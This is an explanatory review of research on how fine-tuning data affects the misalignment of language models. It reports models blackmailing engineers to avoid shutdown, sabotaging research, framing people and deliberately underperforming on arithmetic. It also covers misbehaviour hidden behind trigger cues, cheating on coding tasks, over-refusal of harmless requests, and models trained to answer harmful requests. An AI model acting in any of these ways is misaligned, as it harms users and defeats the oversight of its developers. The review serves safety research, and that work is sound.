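Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts in *Conditional misalignment*. From a collection of 6,000 recipes, they built training sets in which 10%, 20% or 30% were fish or seafood recipes with something dangerous in them, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod. The rest were safe recipes without fish. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on these sets and asked each model eight general questions, once in the usual form and once with a mention of fish or the sea.

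Fine-tuned on data with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. In both models, the average rate of misaligned answers to sea-related questions rose with the share of poisonous recipes.

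The paper's appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of the usual questions even with 10% poisonous recipes, although the main text reports a rate of zero on these questions for every share. At higher shares, more misalignment appeared without any mention of the sea.

The effect was much larger when the team mixed insecure code with helpful chat. Without a cue, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4% and GPT-4.1's below 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then added a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string.

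| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with coding prompt | GPT-4.1, with coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Average misalignment rises with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions it falls over part of the range. This happened with GPT-4o when a user offered to grant it one wish. The team trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

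Training on chat after the insecure code left much less misalignment. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. Nearly all of these answers came from two of the eight questions. The coding prompt still made misaligned answers more likely, but they were so rare that calling the model secretly misaligned would be an overstatement.

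Reframing the harmful examples can also create cues that trigger misalignment. After training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question was placed inside a similar classroom request. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. This kind of training had seemed harmless in the original experiments.

Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers under prompts that merely asked it to be direct and honest, though the same prompts had no such effect on the original model. They also inoculated models against taking on Hitler's identity by telling them during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Afterward, an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character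 could bring the identity back. A developer would have trouble guessing such cues in advance.

Two changes to the inoculated training data reduced misaligned answers. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Including the reasoning behind the wrong answers cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

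A similar pattern has appeared in a more realistic setting than these small fine-tuning experiments. Dubiński and colleagues recount that Anthropic researchers gave chat-based safety training to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model's misalignment disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

### How contrasting examples teach a model when to misbehave

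Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning strengthens both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency to misbehave when the prompt has certain features. Benign data reduces the general tendency but may leave the conditional one in place.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the tendency to misbehave be

w₀ + w₁c

where c is the strength of the cue: 1 for a fish recipe, 0.5 for a question about a fishing trip and 0 for a prompt that has nothing to do with fish. Both weights start at 0. Poisonous recipes train the tendency toward 1, and safe recipes train it toward 0.

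| Training data | Unrelated question | Fishing-trip question | Fish recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes only | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The same, mixed with safe recipes without fish | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Poisonous fish recipes first, safe recipes without fish afterward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Equal numbers of poisonous and safe fish recipes | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Training on poisonous fish recipes alone raises both weights to 0.5, so the behavior spreads to unrelated questions, as it did with the old bird names. Training on safe recipes without fish lowers w₀ to 0. If both kinds of recipe are in the same run, w₁ rises to 1 to compensate, and the model learns to misbehave only when the cue is present. If the safe recipes come in a later run, w₁ stays at 0.5 because no example in that run contains the cue or rewards the bad behavior.

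The results for insecure code went in the same direction, with later chat training leaving less misalignment when the cue was present than mixing did. The difference was far larger there than in the toy model, and the two experiments may not have used the same amounts of data.

The last row of the table helps reconcile two findings. In the health experiment of Wang and colleagues, data with one quarter bad advice and three quarters correct advice still caused misalignment on general questions. In the chat experiment, data that was only one tenth benign nearly eliminated it. Chat and code are easy to tell apart, but correct and incorrect health advice answer the same kinds of question, so the prompt offers no cue that separates them and the model settles on a weaker general tendency.

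General chat can therefore look like the better remedy on a general test, because it makes the bad behavior easier to confine to prompts that contain the cue. Removing the behavior from those prompts requires benign examples that also contain the cue, such as safe fish recipes or secure code. Retraining on secure code lowered the rate of insecure code, which is consistent with this.

Kaplan's results with reasoning may be another case of this. All the harmful examples were direct answers, so the absence of reasoning may have become part of the context in which the model misbehaves. Consistent with this, some of the drift seemed to disappear when Kaplan replaced the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence. But the model's own reasoning hid clearly more of the drift, so its content must matter too.

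The toy example leaves out the most worrying part of the recipe experiment. Mentioning a fishing trip made the model give many kinds of bad advice, even though its training data covered only poisonous food. The cue evidently controls something broader than a habit about recipes, perhaps one of the personas that narrow training strengthens.

### Could a wanted behavior be confined in the same way?

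The same mechanism might affect behavior a developer wants to keep. This is an inference from the experiments on misalignment, none of which tested it.

Suppose the lock assistant's refusals all come in the first message of a plain chat, while the added recipes and programming help come from long conversations and files. The model could then learn to refuse only in plain chats, so the added data would leave refusals intact there but weaken them in new contexts.

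An average score could easily hide the loss. In this invented example, nine-tenths of the test requests come from plain chats.

| Training data | Refusals in plain chats | Refusals in files | Average over the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 95% | 75% | 93.0% |
| Refusals and unrelated data | 97% | 45% | 91.8% |

The average falls by about one point, even though refusals in files fall by thirty. Kaplan found a real case of this masking in a preliminary test of seven traits. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while one trait's score fell by about 18.

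Benign data may also weaken wanted behavior less than unwanted behavior. A helpful assistant can consistently give out recipes and refuse to help with a burglary, so ordinary helpful examples may do little to weaken the refusals, though they do much more to weaken a tendency to poison people. The implanted false beliefs in Qwen and Gemma mostly survived mixing with web text, which also suggests that unrelated data doesn't always confine what a model has learned.

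The developer could test for confinement by training three models. The first would get only the refusals. The second would also get the same recipes, but only in long conversations and files. The third would get the recipes in plain chats as well, so that context no longer predicted whether to refuse. If only the second model refused less often in files than the first, the contrast between contexts would be the likely cause. If refusals in files fell equally in the second and third models, dilution would be a better explanation.

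## When broader alignment data works better

The strongest evidence against a general preference for narrow data comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025, its researchers reported that models from across the industry sometimes did serious harm in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They call this agentic misalignment because the model acts as an agent and does harm to protect itself or its goals.

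In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to Claude 4's safety training data, which was almost all ordinary chat with no tools for the model to use. They argue that in a scenario unlike chat, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AI characters in dramatic stories. One sign of this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

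### Training on scenarios like the test

The team measured misalignment with three honeypots, which are scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. The temptations were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. To reduce misalignment, the team had Claude generate more scenarios of the same kind and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The average misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

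The team then kept this type of scenario and improved the responses. They gave Claude an extra instruction while it generated them, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%.

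The assistant does the right thing in both sets of transcripts, so the gain must come from something else in the responses. The reasoning in the two sets differs only in degree, though. In a published example from the first set, the assistant also objects that sabotage would compromise its integrity, but most of its analysis is about how to reach its assigned goals.

### Advice on somebody else's dilemma

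The most efficient dataset looked much less like the tests. In its conversations, the user faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, while the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defenses should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure. It suggests working out why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and keeping human approval for the actions that could do the most damage.

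| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, aligned responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest test-like dataset with 1/28 as many tokens. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behavior in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. The audit matters more than the honeypot scores because a developer who trains a model on a test's scenarios can no longer use that test to judge how the model behaves elsewhere.

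Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of training on test-like scenarios. Its training included them and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the audit. The audit also has gaps, and Anthropic has since found more concerning behavior by exploring a broad range of simulated deployments.

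To produce the advice data, Claude wrote a user's message, revised it, drafted a response with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and then rewrote the response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Skipping the revision of the message gave a misalignment rate of 2%, which is within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite gave 19%, almost as high as with no training. The dilemmas were presumably just as varied without the rewrite, so their variety alone did very little to reduce misalignment.

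A more superficial kind of variety helped somewhat in reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues took chat exercises built around harmful requests and jailbreaks, left the user's message unchanged, and added more elaborate system prompts and definitions of tools that the model never needed. Mixing in these exercises made the model's honeypot scores improve faster, by a small but significant amount. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so either could be responsible.

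The team also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The advantage persisted when the team applied reinforcement learning to a smaller Claude model, but that training rewarded harmlessness, which the documents had already taught. This was a much easier test than OpenAI's, which found that similar effects tended to disappear after math and coding training.

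### Teaching the reasons before the examples

Kutasov was also a senior author of *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which separated the reasons from the examples. The researchers first trained a base model on synthetic documents discussing its model spec, a description of how the developer wants the model to behave, and then fine-tuned it on example conversations.

Their simplest experiment used two specs that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by a concern for affordability and the other by an attachment to America. The team trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The copy trained on the affordability spec then favored affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more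 pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

In the Bayesian terms used for the old bird names, the cheese conversations fit both values equally well, so they can't favor either one, but the documents change the prior odds.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec explaining, among other things, how a fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, but in the tests the model worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced.

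| | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Models trained on the documents and then on conversations without reasoning did better than models trained only on conversations with reasoning.

The documents added 41 million tokens that the other models did not get, so part of the advantage could come from extra training. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, and the documents helped at every size. When the conversations contained no reasoning, adding the documents let Qwen2.5 reach a similar result with about a fortieth as many. On Qwen3, however, training only on conversations with reasoning worked about as well once there were enough of them, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero. Enough conversations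 can apparently replace the documents, at least on a test where near-perfect scores are this easy to reach.

Another experiment compared three specs with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for each rule, and the third broke each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and all three used the same amount of training data. Adding reasons and adding subrules both reduced misalignment. The two differed more clearly in how often a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify a harmful action.

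| Harmful reinterpretation of the rules | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The lock assistant's developer might write similarly detailed subrules for landlords and parents. Subrules helped too, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer vague principles to precise rules.

### A narrow target that left an incoherent character

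Breadth can also help when most developers would train against the target behavior. A helpful-only model, for example, complies with every request, including harmful ones. Researchers use such models to measure dangerous abilities that an ordinary model would refuse to demonstrate.

Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, first trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on a narrow dataset that taught them to comply with harmful requests, adding only math problems to preserve general ability. The models learned to comply but showed some emergent misalignment. They very often expressed regret when a user asked about a harmful answer they had just given. They also tended to keep helping with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse. Training on the same amount of benign data produced neither harmful compliance nor severe misalignment,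 so the fine-tuning process itself was not the cause.

The researchers then wrote a constitution for a helpful-only character and added questions and answers about it to both SFT and reinforcement learning. In another version, they also added synthetic documents. Emergent misalignment fell, and the models expressed regret less often and more reliably followed instructions to refuse. They still complied with nearly all harmful requests without such instructions, so the extra data did not weaken the target behavior.

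The repair was incomplete, and the models still agreed with users' delusions despite training meant to stop this. Models trained on documents were more likely to deliberately underperform on arithmetic when a good score threatened a goal they had been assigned. Some also still described themselves as harmless assistants. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger note that they had to specify behaviors such as obeying a prompt that asks for refusals, because a general description of the character did not produce them.

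Besides the character questions, the new versions had a different reward in reinforcement learning. The judge scored responses to harmful requests by how well they followed the constitution, and part of the improvement could come from this change.

### Why this variety doesn't dilute the behavior

Broader data plausibly worked in these cases because the same principles account for how the assistant behaves in the advice, the stories and the honeypot transcripts, even though they differ in format and subject. Each new kind of example is therefore further evidence for those principles, whereas recipes are not evidence for a rule about locks.

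The developer of the lock assistant could add conversations about reading a partner's messages, borrowing a neighbor's ladder or returning a lost wallet. These don't need to involve locks or refusals. If the assistant's answers show respect for what belongs to other people, they support the reason for refusing to open a stranger's shed. They also support helping the user open their own filing cabinet, which a general habit of refusing would not.

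A small linear model shows the difference from dilution. Let the tendency to show a behavior in one context be

s + c

where s is a weight that all contexts share and c is a weight that belongs to that context alone. All weights start at zero. The training data cover n contexts that call for the behavior, with a target of 1, and m contexts that call for an ordinary answer, with a target of 0. Gradient descent fits all of them exactly and ends with

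s = n / (n + m + 1)

In a context absent from training, c is still zero, so the tendency there is simply s.

| Contexts that call for the behavior | Contexts that call for an ordinary answer | Tendency in a new context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.50 |

Every row has a perfect score on the training contexts, so a test on those contexts would show no difference between rows. Contexts that share the reason raise the tendency elsewhere, and unrelated ones lower it. The formula doesn't include the number of examples, so ten thousand variations on one honeypot would count as one context.

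The result depends on whether the examples involve the shared weight s. A new context, however unusual, leaves s unchanged if it affects only its own c. This may have been true of the advice data without the final rewrite. Something similar may explain why training monitors on other failures helped a great deal with scheming but not with jailbreaks.

### Evidence for and against a shared reason

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice data works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. Their experiments don't isolate the reasoning, because the final rewrite could also have changed the advice itself, its length or its tone. A direct test would keep the same dilemmas and improved advice but delete the explanations. The number of transcripts is a less likely cause of the differences, because the team got similar results when it repeated some of the comparisons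 with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset.

The advice was also closer to the tests than its format suggests. To generate it, the team gave Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles. Li and colleagues similarly wrote their spec about self-preservation and protecting goals, the motives their tests provoke. In both studies, the researchers already knew what was going wrong when they chose the shared reason. A developer who doesn't know this may get much less from equally varied data.

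Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested more directly whether giving reasons helps, and found little benefit. They wrote three constitutions that gave the model the same five rules: to be honest, to do no serious harm, not to cheat on evaluations, to prefer certain cheeses and to favor America. One constitution gave no reasons. Another told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the first four rules from American interests, explaining, for example, that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

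They trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on each constitution and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking the rules. One experiment rewarded answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. Halfway through, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. Neither the rate of harmful answers nor the results of wider misalignment tests differed consistently among the three constitutions. All three models argued their way around the harm rule about equally often, whereas reasons had greatly reduced this in the Qwen models.

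Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect. The reason they gave for every rule, American interests, also offers little help in deciding whether a particular request is harmful, while the reasons in the Qwen experiment were written to explain each rule. It isn't clear that the model connected the rules to the shared reason. Later training often eroded the preference for America but mostly left the cheese preference intact, which would be odd if the cheese preference depended on the preference for America. The study is good evidence that attaching the same reason to every rule is not enough.

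Attempts to reproduce the midtraining results from outside Anthropic have had mixed success. Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment with six models and asked whether the documents and the cheese conversations did more together than separately. If T is the strength of the intended value, the extra effect of combining them is

T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

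This was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. In Llama, for instance, the combination strengthened the pro-American value but not the concern for affordability. In three models, the pro-American documents had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations. Each result comes from a single run, but a dependable method should have worked more consistently.

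The large drop in agentic misalignment held up much better when Baines and colleagues retested the released Qwen2.5 models. They measured 67% misalignment before training, 48% after fine-tuning alone, and 3% with both fine-tuning and the documents. But the improvement was fragile. When they trained the model again with 2% of the fine-tuning responses reversed to violate the spec, misalignment rose from 6% to 31%. It was 65% with the same reversals but no documents, so the documents still gave some protection. Baines and colleagues describe a similar limit in *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho and colleagues, 2026), which found benefits in several settings but weaker benefits when a model had to resist active pressure or faced conflict after SFT.

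The rules in their fictional shipping charter have little in common. They trained models on documents about all seven clauses, then fine-tuned them on assignments that needed only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when descriptions replaced the documents that worked through cases under those two clauses. Some of the charter's clauses are tie-breakers, such as giving the job to the crew with the lower registry rank. A model couldn't work out a rule like that from a general principle, so the shared-reason explanation predicts weak results here.

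Another possible explanation is that the documents make AI alignment a more prominent subject for the model. OpenAI's experiment with stories about AI behavior offers some support for this. On chat tests, models trained on stories of bad behavior scored as well as or better than a model trained on no stories, and on one benchmark they beat the model trained on stories of good behavior. But prominence can't explain the original cheese result, because both sets of documents discussed the same cheeses and training on them produced different values.

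### Results from other companies

Anthropic employees or fellows wrote or supervised most of the successful studies, and several people worked on more than one. Two results from outside Anthropic make it less likely that the benefits depend on its models or methods.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapted the recipe for Gemini 3 Flash, fine-tuning it on single exchanges in which the assistant gives advice on difficult situations. Fine-tuning improved the model's results on all four tests, which covered long conversations with a deluded user, tool use under pressure to break rules, agentic misalignment, and an auditor's five-turn attempts to make it violate a trait. Midtraining on documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts.

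In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning that included a small share of conversations testing traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one given the same amount of reinforcement learning without those conversations. The benchmarks covered problems including deception, cheating on tasks and harmful advice.

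In the most informative part of that study, the trait data came only from conversations about health. The model still improved on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health, so the data didn't need to cover a wide range of subjects. The health conversations may have varied in other ways, though, such as the trait they tested or the pressure the user applied. The result fits an explanation based on shared traits better than one based on variety alone. It also suggests that a model can learn a broad disposition without written explanations to copy, since reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses. In the risk-aversion experiments, too, a plain statement of character often worked better than a constitution with added worked examples.

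The examples may also share a pattern the developer never intended. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to show appropriate agency, so they wrote conversations in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request leaves out something important. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each conversation was reasonable by itself, and the researchers saw the pattern only when they looked at the dataset as a whole.

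## Choosing, weighting and ordering the data

Once the developer of the lock assistant has some kinds of extra data in mind, they still have to decide how much of each to use, which examples to pick and when in training they should appear. Researchers have tested these choices mostly on refusals of harmful requests, which are easy to count.

### How large a share

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% for five 3-billion-parameter models with different pretraining. The total number of conversations stayed fixed, so every extra safety example replaced a general one. For some of the models, about a tenth of the pretraining documents included a short first-person comment in which an assistant judged the text by a written constitution.

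Adding any safety examples to the mixture made jailbreaks much less successful, and raising their share above 5% brought only modest further gains. The share barely affected scores on two tests of the models' values, which measured how well a model followed the constitution and how often it chose a risky option in a moral dilemma. The models that had seen the comments from the start of pretraining did best on both tests at every share. The safety examples thus mainly strengthened the behavior they showed, which was handling harmful requests.

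The 5% figure doesn't carry over to small runs. In the standard mixture of 300,000 conversations, 5% is 15,000 examples, but in a run with 1,000 examples it is only 50.

A developer who expects further training may also want a larger share of safety data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models right after safety training and again after later fine-tuning. Safety improved at both points as the share of safety data rose, but it improved faster when measured after the later fine-tuning. Testing only right after safety training would therefore understate the value of the extra safety data. The models' usefulness declined gradually as the share rose.

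Another option is to include a small share of the original target-behavior data in every later fine-tuning run. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the rate at about 2%. Developers can do this only if they control the later runs, which they don't when customers do the fine-tuning.

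Adding more of one kind of data reduces the share of the others. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers added many more refusals but kept the number of general examples the same. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and the model refused nearly twice as many harmless requests. Restoring the share fixed most of the problem. The right overall proportion can evidently still leave a gap in one subject, since the model refused some users who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers also gave more weight to examples of that kind.

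*DataRx* (2026) reports that adding more safety data can make a model less safe. Researchers fine-tuned models on math problems mixed with safe examples from one of two public datasets. With the first, Aegis, a small number of examples greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. With the second, BeaverTails, safety got worse as the share of safe examples rose. The paper suggests that the Aegis examples covered too few kinds of risk and that the BeaverTails examples were noisy. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both give developers a reason to check which examples they are adding before they add more.

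### Which examples to rehearse

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) developed a way to choose safety examples for a fine-tuning run on 20,000 ordinary instructions. They started with 2,483 public safety examples. A classifier sorted these by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. A language model also labeled each example with categories of harm, such as theft or hate speech. The method keeps only refusals of harmful requests and draws equally from every category.

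The table shows the average harm score of Llama 2 7B on a scale from 0 to 4. Without safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals, balanced over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

With either method, a few hundred examples, just over 1% of the run, removed most of the harm. The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction from 0.05% additional data, but its tables show that reduction with 100 examples, or 0.5%.

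Careful selection of safety examples helped most at around 150 examples and hardly at all at 1,000. A developer would need roughly 325 random examples to match the score of 250 selected ones. Saving 75 examples may not justify labeling 2,483, unless safety examples are scarce. A better reason to use fewer safety examples is that the models refused more harmless requests as the number grew.

The main experiment may not test forgetting, because it appears to use the base version of Llama 2, which had few refusals to forget. Pham and colleagues also tested the instruction-trained version of Llama 3, which did have refusals to forget. With 100 examples, selection lowered that model's harm score from 0.83 to 0.70, so selection seems to help with retaining refusals too.

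They also suggest that the results with BeaverTails may have been poor because many of its safe answers don't show a model when to refuse. When they rewrote the dataset's answers to harmful requests as refusals, these led to fewer successful attacks at every amount than the answers it already labels safe.

Even with well-chosen requests, the developer has to decide what the model should learn from them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two kinds of rehearsal. They trained models on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after the other, and mixed the same 500 safety examples into each stage. The loss was

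L = L_task + β L_responses + α L_original

L_responses is the ordinary SFT loss on the written responses. L_original is the squared difference between the scores that the trained model and the original model give to every possible next token. Setting α or β to zero turns off one kind of rehearsal.

The table shows how Mistral 7B changed compared with the original model, in percentage points.

| Rehearsal | Harmful requests answered | Difficult harmless requests refused |
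|---|---|---|
| Written responses (β = 1, α = 0) | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| Original model's scores (β = 0, α = 1) | −5.4 | +5.1 |

Training on the written responses went beyond preserving Mistral's safety and taught it many new refusals, including refusals of harmless requests, even though 150 of the 500 examples showed the assistant helping with a harmless request. The original Mistral must have answered more than half of the harmful requests, because the share it answered fell by 51 points. Training to match the original model's scores kept Mistral close to its original behavior. Llama 3 8B showed the same contrast. Task performance stayed similar in all cases, so testing only programming or science would have missed the over-refusal.

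If the lock assistant already meets its specification, the developer should therefore match its scores during later training. If it doesn't, matching them would also preserve its mistakes, so the developer needs corrected responses instead.

### When to add the general data

Unrelated data can affect a behavior very differently depending on when it enters training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on 9,963 responses, written by Claude, that apply a philosophy of impermanence, to make the model less likely to do harm to protect itself. They measured this tendency with fictional scenarios about murder and exfiltration, and general ability with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The unrelated data was ordinary instructions that Qwen itself had answered.

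| Training | Science questions correct | Misaligned in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 40–46% |
| Target examples only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Target examples, then general data | 71% | 41% |
| Both mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |

Both schedules restored the model's scientific ability, but only mixing from the start kept the target behavior. The mixed model's murder rate was 5%, far below the sequential model's. The size of the difference is uncertain because the sequential model came from an earlier series of runs and the paper gives two figures for its murder rate, 35% and 48%.

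It also mattered who wrote the general answers. When Claude Sonnet answered the same instructions instead of Qwen, the mixed model got only 39% of the science questions right. Its misalignment stayed near zero, so the change of author reduced the model's ability without affecting the target behavior. A developer can easily avoid this loss by having the original model answer the general prompts before training.

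It is harder to choose which model should write the target examples. In smaller experiments on animal welfare and self-preservation, explanations written by GPT-4.1 taught the behavior more strongly than explanations written by the model in training, but they also lowered that model's scores on science questions more.

de la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned two finished models on general data to see how much of the behavior would survive. At its worst point, a model that had learned from conversations alone had lost 88% of its improvement. A model that had also been through midtraining on documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

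If a model goes through several later stages of fine-tuning, the last may matter most. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried all six orders of their three tasks without rehearsal. Every order left the models answering more harmful requests than before, and much of the variation between orders depended on which task came last. A developer who tests safety after the first stage could therefore get a misleading result.

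A simple change to the training examples can also make a behavior spread further. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to put its final answers to math problems in a box, but it boxed only 10% of its answers to other questions. When each training response also stated "I always put my final answer in a box", the share rose to 95%. However, a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes raised it to 63%, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A developer who adds reasons to the examples should therefore also train a model with irrelevant sentences in the same places. Otherwise, they may mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the reasons.

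### Penalties and other constraints

A developer can also limit what training changes. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to train a model on a task without side effects, using only a small set of alignment examples. In one experiment, Qwen3 8B was supposed to learn to give harmful medical advice but stay well-behaved on every other subject. The goal is artificial, but it tests whether a method can confine a behavior to one subject.

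The simplest method mixes about 300 alignment examples into the training data, with or without extra weight. Another applies a penalty like that of Zhao and colleagues to the alignment prompts. Gradient projection changes the direction of each update. If g is the gradient from the task and a is the gradient from the alignment examples, the optimizer uses

g − (g · a / ‖a‖²) a

This removes the part of the task update that would change the loss on the alignment examples, at least for small steps.

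The researchers plotted each method's success on the medical task against its alignment on general questions. No method scored high on both. Increasing a method's strength improved alignment but reduced success on the task. The penalty and DPO offered the best compromises. Mixing in the alignment examples without extra weight slightly lowered general alignment, while giving them more weight raised it but made the model worse at the task.

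This seems to conflict with the interleaving experiments of Kaczér and colleagues, where 5% benign data removed most of the misalignment. The two studies mixed in nearly the same amount, since 5% of Kaczér and colleagues' 5,400 training examples is 270. But Azarbal and colleagues had only 221 distinct examples, some of which were good only in comparison with a worse answer, and a more varied safety dataset worked better in their own tests. They also counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 80 out of 100, while Kaczér and colleagues used 30. Mixing may therefore have removed the worst answers in both studies without making the rest as good as the original model's.

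The second experiment trained a small Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, using data with a flaw that a developer could easily overlook. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. The model got better at math, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, even about medicine and capital cities. The alignment examples showed the assistant correcting users about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best compromise, although results varied widely between the six training seeds.

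The alignment examples gave more protection when they were closer to the problem. Only corrections about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic.

A toy version shows the same limit. The researchers taught a model to assign colors to points by a rule that depended on an accompanying word, then reversed the colors for words about positive emotions. The model began to get every other category wrong. Adding one word from another category mostly fixed that one word. Adding five usually helped other categories too, but words for negative emotions recovered slowest, probably because they were most like the words whose colors had changed. This suggests that the lock assistant most needs examples of the permitted requests closest to the forbidden ones.

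Some constraints work well with one training method and badly with another. Preventive steering adds a direction associated with an "evil" persona to the model's activations during training and removes it afterward, so the weights shift less in that direction. In Kaczér and colleagues' SFT experiments, it cut emergent misalignment by 97% on average, slightly more than selected benign data did. With reinforcement learning on math problems, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but adding steering left it at 66% or lowered it to 38%, depending on the strength. Interleaving benign data did not harm learning there.

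*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes replacing the inoculation prompt with a removable adapter. The developer removes the adapter before deployment, so no similar prompt should be able to bring back the unwanted behavior.

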